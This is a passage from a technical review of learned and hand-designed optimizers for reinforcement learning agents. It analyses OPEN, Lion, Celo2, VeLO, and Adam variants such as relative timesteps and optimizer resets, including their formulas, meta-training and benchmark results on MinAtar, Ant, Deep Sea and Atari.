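A recurrent network with a memory of eight numbers per weight processes the inputs, followed by two layers of 16 neurons. The whole optimizer has roughly a thousand parameters. For weight $i$ it outputs a direction $d_i$, a magnitude $m_i$ and a noise level $\delta_i$, which combine into

$$\hat u_i = 0.001\, d_i\, e^{0.001\, m_i} + 0.001\, \delta_i\, \zeta_i, \qquad \zeta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

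The first term is the update from the 2022 tradeoffs study. Unlike Optim4RL's update, it can point in any direction regardless of the gradient's sign, and it can be non-zero when the gradient is zero. Goldie and colleagues chose it because it can cover many orders of magnitude without large network outputs. But with these constants, $m_i$ would have to reach about 2,300 to make a step ten times longer, so $d_i$ probably determines most of the step's size.

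The second term applies only to the policy network, because the value network does not need to explore. An agent normally explores by drawing each action at random, independently of the others. A random change to the weights instead alters the policy for whole episodes, so the agent can favour an unusual sequence of actions many times in a row. Earlier work by Plappert and colleagues removed the noise and drew new noise between rounds of data collection. OPEN leaves the noise in the weights, so they take a random walk whose step size OPEN controls.

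This noise can also move the weights of a dormant neuron until it becomes active again. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits the noise with aiding exploration and preventing plasticity loss by reawakening dormant neurons. The noise can do this directly only in the policy network, so OPEN has to rely on the first term for the value network.

Finally, OPEN subtracts the average update from every update:

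$$u_i = \hat u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat u_j, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i - u_i$$

The sum of the weights then stays constant, so they cannot all drift in the same direction. Without this step, weights sometimes grew until the computation failed, especially in robot control, where policies may use an exponential to compute the spread of their actions. The step rules out some updates, but Goldie and colleagues found that hand-designed optimizers also produce updates that average nearly zero.

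### Meta-training on the final return

Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN with ES. In each generation, they trained agents from start to finish with 64 slightly different versions of the optimizer (32 for Ant) and ranked the versions by final return. Because the ES estimate uses only the ranks, multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change it. The meta-objective contains no term for dormancy or exploration, so OPEN learns to reduce dormancy or add noise only if doing so raises the final return.

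For Breakout, OPEN uses the optimizer from generation 312, which was reached after about 20,000 complete training runs. Meta-training for one environment took 16 to 32 GPU-days, far less than VeLO needed but far more than Optim4RL's few GPU-hours.

### Results on single environments

The simplest test was whether OPEN could learn a good rule for one environment. Goldie and colleagues meta-trained a separate optimizer for each of Asterix, Breakout, Freeway, Space Invaders and Ant, and tested each one on the environment it was trained on, with 16 random seeds. They compared the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs. The baselines were Adam, RMSProp, VeLO, Optim4RL, Lion (a short update formula found by program search) and a learned optimizer called No Features.

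No Features is the most informative baseline for testing the claim about inputs. It has the same kind of network as OPEN and the same meta-training on agents, but it receives only the gradient and six averages of it, and it has no noise output.

OPEN did significantly better than every baseline on Asterix, Breakout and Freeway. It did about as well as Lion on Space Invaders, and about as well as the hand-designed optimizers on Ant, the task VeLO had failed on.

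The paper is inconsistent about No Features on Ant. In the main text, Goldie and colleagues write that in every environment OPEN beat No Features and the other learned optimizer trained for reinforcement learning. In the appendix, they describe OPEN, No Features and the hand-designed optimizers as comparable on Ant. If the appendix is right, meta-training on Ant was enough to produce a competitive optimizer for Ant without inputs aimed at reinforcement learning.

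The tasks' difficulties may explain this. On Ant, OPEN learned to add very little noise, which suggests that the robot needs little exploration. The Ant agent's neurons also use tanh, a smooth function, so they cannot become dormant in the same way as ReLU neurons. Inputs and noise that counter dormancy and poor exploration would then help little.

OPEN often had lower returns than other optimizers early in training and overtook them later. VeLO also tends to improve late, which may have hurt it on Ant, but OPEN's slow early progress evidently did not prevent a high final return. OPEN's meta-training, unlike VeLO's, included the effect of each update on the data that the agent collected afterwards.

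### One optimizer for four games

Goldie and colleagues next meta-trained a larger version of OPEN on the four MinAtar games together, for 300 generations and about 60 GPU-days. They divided each game's return by Adam's and averaged over the games. OPEN was the only optimizer with a higher combined score than Adam, even though they had tuned Adam separately for each game. Larger versions of No Features and Optim4RL, meta-trained for the same number of generations, scored well below Adam.

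The combined score hides large differences between games. OPEN's return was about twice Adam's on Asterix and clearly higher on Breakout, but slightly lower on Freeway and Space Invaders. An optimizer that doubles Adam's return on one game can get only two thirds of Adam's return on each of the other three and still average 1, the same as Adam. Meta-training used the same kind of average, so it rewarded large gains on Asterix more than small improvements on the other games. Goldie and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that balancing the games better would help.

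### Gridworlds and Craftax

These tests used the same environments for meta-training and evaluation, so they measure how well OPEN can fit a task. To measure meta-generalization, Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN on randomly generated gridworlds. The worlds were between 4 and 11 squares wide, with one to six objects, rewards between −1 and 1, and episodes of 20 to 750 steps. Every agent's network had layers of 16 neurons. They tuned Adam on the same gridworlds with the same kind of agent.

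They then tested both optimizers on six kinds of gridworld outside this distribution, three of them mazes, with layers of 8 to 128 neurons and 64 seeds for each. OPEN did better than Adam in every combination. In five of the six, its relative advantage was larger for some network sizes not used in meta-training than for the size that was. It also did better than Adam when training was shorter or longer than in meta-training, except on two of the gridworlds at the shortest length. OPEN's slow start probably explains this exception, since a short run leaves less time to catch up.

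Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights enemies, differs from other gridworlds much more than a gridworld maze does. Without further meta-training, OPEN did much better on it than Adam with its gridworld settings, and only slightly worse than Adam tuned on Craftax. These results are averages over 32 seeds.

Differences in the settings complicate both comparisons. Adam's step size was 0.0001 after tuning on gridworlds and 0.0005 after tuning on Craftax, so the untuned Adam used a fifth of the step size that suited the game. This may explain part of OPEN's advantage over it. The tuned Adam also had PPO settings chosen for Craftax, which gave it about 234,000 updates in 30 million steps of play, compared with about 47,000 for OPEN. OPEN came close to it with a fifth of the updates. A run of Adam with OPEN's PPO settings and a newly tuned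 step size would separate these effects, but the paper does not include one.

Goldie and colleagues also meta-trained OPEN on Asterix with a different algorithm, PQN, which learns the value of each action and has no separate policy network. After a slow start, OPEN again finished well above Adam across 64 seeds. The design is therefore not specific to PPO, but they meta-trained a new optimizer for PQN and did not test whether one meta-trained with PPO would transfer.

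### Removing one part at a time

No Features lacks all of OPEN's additions, so it cannot show which of them matter. To find out, Goldie and colleagues ran an ablation study on a shortened version of Breakout. They removed one part of OPEN, meta-trained 17 optimizers without it, and used each to train 64 agents. They trained the same numbers of optimizers and agents with the complete OPEN.

| Removed part | Final return | Dormant neurons |
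|---|---|---|
| Progress through all of training | lower | not discussed |
| Progress through the current batch | lower | not discussed |
| Dormancy score | much lower | many more |
| Layer position | lower | more |
| Learned noise | lower | more |

This is the strongest evidence that the inputs themselves help, because 17 repetitions of meta-training largely rule out luck. The dormancy score mattered a great deal even though the meta-objective did not include dormancy.

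However, the shortened game lasts only 200,000 steps of play, a fiftieth of the normal length, and an agent makes fewer than 800 updates. Plasticity loss usually refers to a decline over long training, so neurons that die within a few hundred updates may instead have died because the optimizer made large or badly directed updates. If so, the dormancy score might have helped mainly by letting OPEN repair damage that an optimizer with better updates would not have caused. The ablations also do not show how much each input contributes over a full run or on any other game.

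In full-length runs, OPEN quickly reduced the number of completely inactive neurons to zero in three of the four MinAtar games, all except Freeway. Agents trained with No Features had more inactive neurons in every game. Since OPEN still did very well on Freeway, Goldie and colleagues suggest that it reduces dormancy only where dormancy limits the return. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one optimizer per game.

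OPEN also learned a kind of step-size schedule. Its updates stayed roughly the same size throughout training while the agent's weights grew, so each update changed them by a smaller proportion. The noise also shrank. Both changes make sense late in training, when the agent has less time to benefit from finding something new.

### Learned noise in Deep Sea

In Deep Sea, the agent earns its reward only by moving right at every step. On large grids the policy gradient initially points left, so an optimizer that is only good at following gradients would fail.

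Goldie and colleagues meta-trained OPEN on Deep Sea with sizes from 4 to 26, for only 48 generations. It struggled at first. They suspected that the policy and the value network need opposite treatment, because following the value network's gradient makes its predictions more accurate, while following the policy's gradient leads to the local maximum of always going left. They therefore gave OPEN a separate set of parameters for each network.

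The OPEN paper compares four versions of the optimizer, with shared or separate parameters and with or without noise, using 128 seeds. Only the version with separate parameters and noise worked across many grid sizes. On small grids it did slightly worse than the same version without noise, probably because it kept exploring after the agent had found the reward.

OPEN also added more noise on larger grids, across sizes from 10 to 50, although it did not receive the grid size as an input. It presumably responded to differences in the gradients, since an agent on a larger grid goes longer without a reward. On a small grid where the reward is four moves away, random play finds it once in 16 episodes, so ES can learn to add noise. The learned rule then transfers to grids where random play almost never succeeds.

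In this experiment, similar gradients within one agent called for different updates. Including Deep Sea in meta-training was not enough when one set of parameters had to handle both networks, which supports the idea that some failures come from the form and inputs of the update rule. But each version had only one short meta-training run, and longer meta-training might have helped the shared version. VeLO's LSTM already gives each tensor its own version of the rule, so a retrained VeLO might separate the two networks by itself, although VeLO has no source of noise.

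### Do the inputs explain VeLO's failure?

The results for No Features on the MinAtar games support the claim. This optimizer was meta-trained on reinforcement learning tasks but without the information OPEN receives about their difficulties, and it did clearly worse than OPEN. It also did worse than Adam when it had to handle four games at once.

But No Features is a poor stand-in for VeLO. It has about a thousand parameters and no access to the loss or to progress through training. VeLO has both inputs and a much larger network that adapts the update rule to each tensor. An optimizer of that size might learn to detect these difficulties from indirect signs, such as many zero gradients in a tensor, which probably indicate dormant neurons. Nobody has retrained a VeLO-sized optimizer with reinforcement learning tasks added, so the claim remains untested for VeLO, the optimizer that prompted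 it.

Another weakness is the small number of meta-training runs. Apart from the ablations, each main result comes from a single optimizer, and the confidence intervals cover only differences between agents trained with it. The 2022 tradeoffs study showed that transfer can vary widely between repeated meta-training runs. One run per design is the usual practice in the field, largely because meta-training takes so much compute, but it means that a gap between OPEN and No Features on any single game could partly be luck.

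*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports less favourable results for OPEN's transfer. It compared several ways of finding learning rules. In one, the language model o3-mini proposed update rules as code, starting from Adam, and received each rule's score before proposing the next. The rules could use all of OPEN's inputs. The researchers tested o3-mini's best rule and the published OPEN optimizer for the four MinAtar games on environments outside MinAtar: four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and Craftax-Classic.

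The language model's rule did better than OPEN on these unfamiliar tasks. It was very similar to Adam and used a step size tuned for Adam in each environment, whereas OPEN had no setting to adjust. Goldie, Wang and colleagues say that OPEN performed well but overfit. They also found that the language model's later attempts to use more of the extra inputs did much worse. Giving OPEN inputs designed for reinforcement learning therefore did not guarantee that it would transfer to other reinforcement learning tasks. Four small games are a narrow meta-training distribution, and a flexible rule with 19 inputs can fit quirks specific to them.

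In the same study, Goldie, Wang and colleagues meta-trained a version of No Features without a recurrent memory. It failed to learn on Ant, although the 2024 version had apparently performed about as well as Adam there. They do not report a similar failure for OPEN without a memory. The extra inputs may therefore matter more when the optimizer has no memory, or one of the single meta-training runs may have turned out badly by chance.

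They also let the language model propose rules using only No Features' inputs, starting from SGD. The result was by far the best in this group, both on the meta-training tasks and on unfamiliar ones. For Ant, the rule adds the current gradient to a mixture of two gradient averages, makes the update 5% larger if the two agree in sign and 5% smaller if they do not, then multiplies it by a tuned step size. No Features' inputs were thus enough for a useful rule on Ant. The neural network lacked a good starting point and a step size suited to the task. Optim4RL's advantage over its competitors has a similar explanation.

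The experiments support the weaker meaning of the claim. On games where dormancy or exploration limits the agent, an optimizer with OPEN's inputs and noise outperformed the same kind of optimizer without them, and sometimes outperformed Adam. The experiments don't explain why VeLO fell below Adam on Ant, where OPEN gained little. Later, Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2, meta-trained only on small image tasks, to train Atari agents with PPO. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used OPEN for agents whose teammates were also learning.

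## Lion and Celo2, simpler update rules found on supervised tasks

OPEN addressed VeLO's failure by giving the optimizer more information about the agent. Lion and Celo2 use less information than VeLO. Neither receives the loss or the fraction of training completed, and both were found using only supervised tasks. Yet both have since trained reinforcement learning agents, and in a 2026 test Celo2 matched a tuned version of Adam on three games where VeLO stalled at a much lower return. Meta-training on supervised tasks alone therefore does not guarantee that an optimizer will fail in reinforcement learning.

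### Lion's formula

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimizer in the form of a short program instead of a neural network. Each program could combine the weight, the gradient, the step size and two stored variables using 45 mathematical functions. The search began with a thousand copies of AdamW. It repeatedly picked two programs at random, copied the better one with a random change, and deleted the oldest. To score a program, they used it to train a small network and measured the network's accuracy or prediction error on held-out data. Starting from AdamW mattered because the best of over two million randomly generated programs was much worse than AdamW.

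The programs overfitted the small tasks, as learned optimizers do. Chen and colleagues therefore tried promising programs on tasks 10 times and then 100 times as large, kept those that still beat the baseline, and simplified the winner partly by hand. The result is Lion:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda w_t\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

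The defaults are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, which gradually shrinks every weight towards zero. The original program computed the sign by dividing an average of gradients by the square root of that average's square, which always gives 1 or −1. Adam divides a similar average by the square root of a separate average of squared gradients, so Lion is still closely related to Adam.

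Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by $\alpha$ at each step. Multiplying all gradients by 1,000 multiplies $c_t$ by 1,000 but doesn't change its sign, so the step stays the same.

The fixed length has a cost when gradients are noisy. If a weight's gradients are pure noise, Adam's averaging cancels much of it, and its typical step shrinks to

$$\alpha \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} \approx 0.23\,\alpha$$

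Lion still takes a full step in a more or less random direction, which helps explain why it usually needs a step size three to ten times smaller than Adam's. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt sign function can cause convergence problems in some models. RLion, a refined version, replaces the sign with the arctangent of the scaled average. Small averages then produce small steps, but the step size again depends on the size of the gradients.

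Lion also limits only the size of each step, so one extreme gradient can still determine the direction of many later steps. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1, jumps to −2,000 for a single step, and then returns to 1. With the default settings, Lion moves the weight the wrong way for another 288 steps, compared with 50 for Adam. PPO implementations usually clip the overall gradient norm, which makes such extremes rarer.

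### Lion on MinAtar and Ant

Goldie and colleagues included Lion and VeLO among the baselines for OPEN and show the scores only in charts. Among the four MinAtar games, Lion matched OPEN only on Space Invaders, and neither Lion nor VeLO had a higher combined score than Adam. They write that Lion transfers to reinforcement learning better than most learned optimizers and attribute this to its simple form.

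Part of Lion's advantage over VeLO may come from tuning. Goldie and colleagues tuned Lion's settings separately for each environment, as they did Adam's, while VeLO is designed to run without tuning. The best settings were as follows:

| Environment | Adam's step size | Lion's step size | Lion's $\beta_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.9 |
| Freeway | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.9 |
| Breakout | 0.01 | 0.0008 | 0.9 |
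| Space Invaders | 0.007 | 0.0008 | 0.99 |
| Ant | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0.9 |

The last column suggests that Lion's defaults do not suit agents well. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, Lion's average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. In the MinAtar games, PPO makes 32 updates on each batch of experience, so the average would span about three batches from different policies. With $\beta_2 = 0.9$, it covers about ten gradients, fewer than PPO computes on one batch. The tuned value was 0.9 in four of the five environments, as one would expect if older gradients are outdated. This evidence is weak because each combination of settings ran on only four seeds, and Adam's tuned settings do not show the same pattern.

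Small batches probably don't explain why Lion failed to beat Adam. Chen and colleagues found that Lion's gains in supervised training shrink when batches have fewer than 64 examples, but the PPO updates used 1,024 timesteps in the games and 640 on Ant. Policy gradients may still be too noisy for Lion at those sizes, since they depend on random actions and uncertain advantage estimates.

### How Celo2 computes an update

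Lion's makers searched for a formula. Moudgil and colleagues kept the neural network but took away most of its control over the size of the update. Unlike its predecessor Celo, Celo2 does not learn a step-size schedule. One step goes as follows:

1. For each weight, Celo2 collects its value, its gradient, three averages of past gradients and several averages of squared gradients. It scales each of these inputs to a standard size across the tensor.
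2. A small network with two layers of eight neurons turns the inputs into one number, the proposed change to that weight.
3. Celo2 orthogonalizes the proposed changes to each weight matrix, using a procedure from the hand-designed optimizer Muon.
4. It divides the result by its root-mean-square size, the square root of the average squared change.
5. It multiplies the update by a step size that the user has chosen, and subtracts it from the weights.

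If $P$ is the orthogonalized proposal for a matrix of $n$ weights, the last two steps are

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\, \frac{P}{\mathrm{rms}(P)} - \alpha \lambda w_t, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(P) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i^2}$$

Unlike in Lion, individual weights can move by different amounts, but the typical change in each matrix is always $\alpha$. Adam updates biases and other parameters that do not form a matrix.

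Orthogonalization treats the proposal as a combination of independent directions, each with its own strength, and makes the strengths nearly equal. Celo2 first scales the whole matrix so that no strength exceeds 1. It then applies a polynomial to the matrix five times, which changes each strength $s$ into

$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5$$

A direction with a strength of 0.9 ends up at 0.68, and one with a strength of 0.1 at 0.71. Directions that rarely appear in the gradients therefore contribute about as much to the update as dominant ones. This can speed up supervised training, but in a reinforcement learning agent some of the weak directions may be mostly noise.

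Meta-training Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours. In the four training tasks, small fully connected networks learned to classify pictures of digits, clothing, everyday objects and house numbers, all reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. Each run lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, and PES updated the learned optimizer every 50 steps. The meta-objective was the average loss over the run, which rewards early progress more than VeLO's meta-objective, the final loss.

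Moudgil and colleagues tested the design choices on a language model with 30 million weights. They used Celo2-base, a version without orthogonalization or Adam:

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Complete Celo2-base | 3.812 |
| Network also outputs a magnitude for each weight | 3.900 |
| No scaling of the output | 3.961 |
| Output scaling added only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No randomly rescaled tasks in meta-training | 4.417 |

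Scaling the output helped only when it was also part of meta-training, so adding it to VeLO without repeating the meta-training might not fix VeLO. The randomly rescaled tasks made the largest difference, even though Celo2 already cancels most differences in gradient size. They probably help because rescaling also changes how strongly a step of fixed size affects the network's predictions, so the update rule has to work even when its steps are effectively too large or too small. These tasks broadened the meta-training distribution, but only within image classification.

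### Gradients a thousand times larger or smaller

Suppose a tensor has two weights with gradients of 0.003 and 0.004. Their root-mean-square size is 0.0035, so after scaling the network receives 0.85 and 1.13. If both gradients were 1,000 times as large, their root-mean-square size would be 3.5 and the network would receive the same two values.

Suppose the network then outputs changes of 0.2 and 0.1. Leaving out orthogonalization for simplicity, Celo2 divides them by their root-mean-square size of 0.158, which gives 1.26 and 0.63. With a step size of 0.0001, the weights move by 0.000126 and 0.000063. Even if unfamiliar inputs made the network's outputs 1,000 times as large, the weights would move by the same amounts.

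The next table compares typical updates when gradients have stayed at one size for a long time, before multiplication by the step size. Adam's $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, the value that Moudgil and colleagues used for agents:

| Size of the gradients | SGD | Adam | Lion | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Celo2 also adjusts immediately to a sudden change, because it computes the scale from the current update. Adam adjusts more slowly. If gradients suddenly became 1,000 times smaller, its average of squared gradients would remain too large, and with the usual settings its steps would stay below a tenth of their normal size for about 9,000 updates.

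Moudgil and colleagues' published code uses a small constant to prevent division by zero. When gradients fall well below 0.00003, this constant also shrinks the network's inputs, so the network may propose a different pattern of changes, although the output still has its full size.

Optim4RL, which lacks such scaling, worked on Ant only after its meta-training included agents with a wide range of gradient sizes. The Celo2 experiments come close to testing whether supervised tasks alone can produce a suitable update rule, although they use games instead of robots.

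### Difficulties that remain

Lion and Celo2 take steps of a fixed size, which does not help exploration. On large Deep Sea grids, the gradient is tiny and at first points away from the reward. SGD would follow it slowly, but Lion and Celo2 step as far as they would for a large gradient, so they quickly settle on the wrong policy. Unlike OPEN, neither deliberately adds noise to the weights.

Scaling also cannot correct a gradient that comes from an outdated TD target or an old policy. Celo2's slowest average covers about 1,000 gradients, or about 31 batches of experience at the 32 updates per batch used in the MinAtar tests. The network could learn to ignore this average when it is misleading, but meta-training did little to encourage this because each task kept the same data set throughout.

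Scaling may even do harm when there is little left to learn. When all the gradients of a matrix are zero, the network still receives the values of the weights, and scaling turns almost any output into a full-size update. Only a smaller step size stops this movement, so the user's schedule has to reduce the step size at the right time.

As a robot policy with continuous actions becomes less random, its gradients grow, and any given change in the weights has a larger effect on the policy. A fixed step size prevents the larger gradients from causing larger weight changes, but each weight change still affects the policy more than before. Celo2's reported tests include no robots, so it is not known how well it would handle this.

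### The 2026 test on games

Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2, AdamW and VeLO to train PPO agents on Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders. Each agent played for 10 million steps, with five seeds per game. Celo2 performed about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower return. The paper plots the returns but gives no exact scores.

The paper calls the games Atari, but they are almost certainly the simplified MinAtar versions that Goldie and colleagues used. All three games are in MinAtar, and the listed PPO settings match theirs, including 64 parallel copies of the game, 128 steps between updates and 10 million steps in total. The agents were also small networks with two layers of 64 neurons, much smaller than those that usually learn full Atari games from screen images, so the result provides little evidence about large agents.

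The PPO experiment does show that Celo2 can handle much longer runs than those it was meta-trained on. If PPO made 32 updates per batch, as in the earlier MinAtar tests, each agent received about 39,000 updates, nearly 20 times as many as in the longest meta-training run.

The test also repeats VeLO's failure on Ant in a different setting. These agents chose from a short list of actions instead of controlling joints, and another research group ran the experiment. AdamW and Celo2 both trained the same agents well, so the games were not too hard for every optimizer. The cause must lie in VeLO or in how it was used, and it differs from Celo2 in several ways:

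| | VeLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-training tasks | a huge variety of supervised tasks | four small image tasks, randomly rescaled |
| Meta-objective | final loss | average loss |
| Receives loss and training progress | yes | no |
| Size of each update | learned | fixed |
| Step size and schedule | learned | tuned on each game |

VeLO's meta-training was far more varied than Celo2's, but VeLO performed much worse. Neither optimizer was meta-trained on reinforcement learning tasks, so the lack of them cannot explain the difference. Such tasks might still have helped VeLO, but Celo2 matched AdamW without them.

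The comparison does not show which of the other differences matters most. VeLO received the training loss at each step, which may have led to poor updates, and its learned schedule may have been unsuited to training agents. Removing the loss input and then fixing the schedule would separate these two explanations, but Moudgil and colleagues did not report such tests.

Celo2 also avoided some of the difficulties OPEN was designed to address. Its agents used tanh neurons, so dormancy was less of a problem than in the MinAtar tests by Goldie and colleagues, which used ReLU. OPEN did significantly better than Adam on Asterix and Freeway, while Celo2 only matched AdamW on them. Information about the agent may therefore help an optimizer outperform Adam, even if it is not needed to match it. This comparison is uncertain because the agents used different neurons.

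### A step size tuned on the games

Celo2's update rule was learned on supervised tasks, but Moudgil and colleagues tuned its step size on the reinforcement learning tasks. They tried seven values between 0.00001 and 0.001, with and without a linear decrease over the run, and reported the setting with the best final performance. The best values were 0.0001 for Asterix, 0.000215 for Freeway and 0.000464 for Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the largest value made training unstable and lowered the return, while the linear decrease helped.

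This is ordinary tuning, which AdamW also received, so it does not make the comparison between these two unfair. It does give both an advantage over VeLO, which used its own schedule. A fairer test would multiply VeLO's updates by a factor that decreases during training, and tune the factor and its rate of decrease on the games. If VeLO then matched AdamW, its update directions would be adequate and its step sizes would explain the earlier gap.

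The step sizes tuned for the three games all fall within the range Moudgil and colleagues used for supervised tasks, from 0.00002 for their largest language model to 0.000464 for the smallest. Celo2 therefore did not need unusually small steps to train agents, but one fixed value would not have suited every task.

AdamW may have been a somewhat weak baseline. Its best step size in all three games was 0.001, the highest value in the stated range, so larger values might have worked better. Goldie and colleagues found that Adam worked best with step sizes of 0.003 on Asterix and 0.007 on Space Invaders, but their agents used a different type of neuron, so these values may not carry over. Moudgil and colleagues also say their AdamW results closely match earlier published ones. With only five seeds, the comparison could also miss moderate differences between AdamW and Celo2.

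### The contribution of hand-designed parts

Celo2 contains so many hand-designed parts that its success cannot be credited to the learned network alone. Adam is probably the least important of these parts on these games. It would update only the biases, which make up less than 2% of the parameters in a connection between two layers of 64 neurons (64 biases and 4,096 weights).

Orthogonalization and output scaling affect almost every weight and could account for much of the result. Neither depends on the learned network, which could be replaced with an ordinary average of past gradients, essentially what Muon uses. On a language model with 124 million weights, a version of Muon with both steps ended with a loss within 0.0005 of the best Celo2 variant's. Moudgil and colleagues report no comparison with Muon on reinforcement learning, and they tested individual components only on language models.

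Running Muon on the same three games, with the same choice of step sizes, would be a simple test of what the learned network adds. If Muon also matched AdamW, Celo2's transfer would come mainly from its sensible hand-designed form and tuned step size, and the four image tasks would have contributed little. If Muon did clearly worse, the network must have learned something from small images that also helps to train agents.

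## Adam and SGD, hand-designed optimizers facing the same change of task

Adam and SGD were not meta-trained, so tasks missing from meta-training cannot explain any trouble they have with reinforcement learning. But like VeLO, they were developed and compared mainly on supervised problems and then used to train agents. Adam's difficulties with agents therefore help show how much of the problem remains when no part of the optimizer is learned.

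They probably understate it, since practitioners have spent years adapting their algorithms to Adam. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes PPO's limit on policy changes and several other standard techniques as workarounds for optimizers built for supervised learning. The paper instead changes Adam itself, based on what happens to its updates when the task changes during training.

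### When gradients suddenly grow

Adam's averages of gradients and squared gradients start at zero and are therefore too small at first, so Adam divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ counts the updates since training began. After several thousand updates, both divisors are practically 1. If the gradients then become much larger, the averages are again far too small, but the divisors no longer correct them.

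Suppose that a weight's gradient has been $g$ for a long time and then becomes $k$ times as large. After $n$ updates at the new size, the two averages are

$$m = \beta_1^n\, g + (1-\beta_1^n)\, k g, \qquad v = \beta_2^n\, g^2 + (1-\beta_2^n)\, k^2 g^2$$

Leaving out the small constant $\epsilon$, Adam's update before multiplication by the step size is

$$u_n = \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{\beta_1^n + k\,(1-\beta_1^n)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^n + k^2 (1-\beta_2^n)}}$$

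When $k$ is very large, the terms from the old gradients no longer matter, and the update approaches

$$\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}}$$

With the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first update after the change is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$. The next updates are larger because the average of gradients adjusts within tens of updates, while the average of squares takes thousands. The size peaks near 6.6 at the 12th update and is still about 3.2 at the 100th. At the start of training, the same gradients would give an update of exactly 1.

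To guard against such jumps, reinforcement learning programs often clip the overall size of the gradient and raise $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$, which keeps the denominator from becoming very small. If a weight's gradient jumps from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, the larger $\epsilon$ lowers the peak update from about 6.6 to about 3.6 times the learning rate. People therefore already use Adam somewhat differently for agents than for image classifiers.

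### Restarting the step count

Ellis and colleagues propose a one-line change called relative timesteps, which resets $t$ to zero whenever the task changes but keeps both averages. In PPO, the reset happens with each new batch of experience. In DQN, it happens when the agent updates its target network, a frozen copy of the value network that computes the TD targets.

Restarting the count multiplies Adam's late-training update by

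$$c_n = \frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^n}}{1-\beta_1^n}$$

which is the inverse of the overshoot for very large $k$. The two cancel, and the update is 1. If the gradients do not grow at all, the same factor makes the steps much smaller than Adam's:

| Updates since the change | Adam, gradients 10 times as large | Adam, vastly larger gradients | Relative timesteps, vastly larger gradients | Relative timesteps, unchanged gradients |
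|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.80 |

The factor $c_n$ depends only on the number of updates since the change. Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, Adam with relative timesteps is therefore the same as ordinary Adam with a fixed step-size schedule that restarts at every change of task. Unlike VeLO, OPEN receives progress through the current batch as an input, so it could learn such a schedule for PPO.

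Ellis and colleagues first tested the method with DQN on ten Atari games that together predict the median score on the full set. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, DQN scored 65.7% with relative timesteps and 28.8% with Adam. The researchers tuned the step size for each method and left the other settings at values that suited Adam, so the comparison should not favour the new method.

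With PPO on 55 Atari games and 10 seeds, relative timesteps did better than Adam in 33 games. Scores in the lower half of the distribution were similar, but at the 75th percentile relative timesteps reached 338% and Adam 220%. The method also beat Adam in a billion-step run of Craftax-Classic, the survival game from the OPEN experiments, most clearly on achievements that agents learn late, such as collecting diamonds.

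Adam loses much of its performance in some games because its correction suits a task that stays the same. Its failure is milder than VeLO's on Ant under ES, where the robot never started to walk. No version of Adam helped in Montezuma's Revenge or Venture, which Ellis and colleagues left out of the 57 Atari games because every method scored zero on them. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to make a long series of correct moves before its first reward, much as in Deep Sea.

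It is less clear that sudden jumps in the gradients cause Adam's losses. When Ellis and colleagues recorded the gradients of PPO agents on Craftax-Classic, their overall size rose by only about 29% after each new batch and then fell below its initial level. For a rise that size, the formula gives a peak update of about 1.27, which poses little danger. The average could hide much larger jumps in single weights or at rare moments, such as an agent's first reward. But the benefit may come mostly from taking smaller steps within each batch, which Ellis and colleagues also suggest as part of the explanation.

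### Clearing Adam's averages

A more drastic repair is to erase everything Adam has stored. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, observe that a DQN agent solves a series of separate regression problems. The target network stays frozen for $K$ updates, usually 8,000, while the value network learns to match its targets. Then the agent copies the value network's weights into the target network, and the next problem begins. Asadi et al. set both of Adam's averages and its step count to zero each time a new problem begins.

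They tested this with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 12 Atari games with 10 seeds each. Resetting raised the median score for every $K$ they tried except $K = 1$, where Adam restarts after every update and so never builds up an average. The best results came from values of $K$ well below 8,000. Resetting at random moments, equally often on average, helped less than resetting when the targets changed. On 55 games, Rainbow with resets and $K = 1{,}000$ had higher mean and median scores than standard Rainbow.

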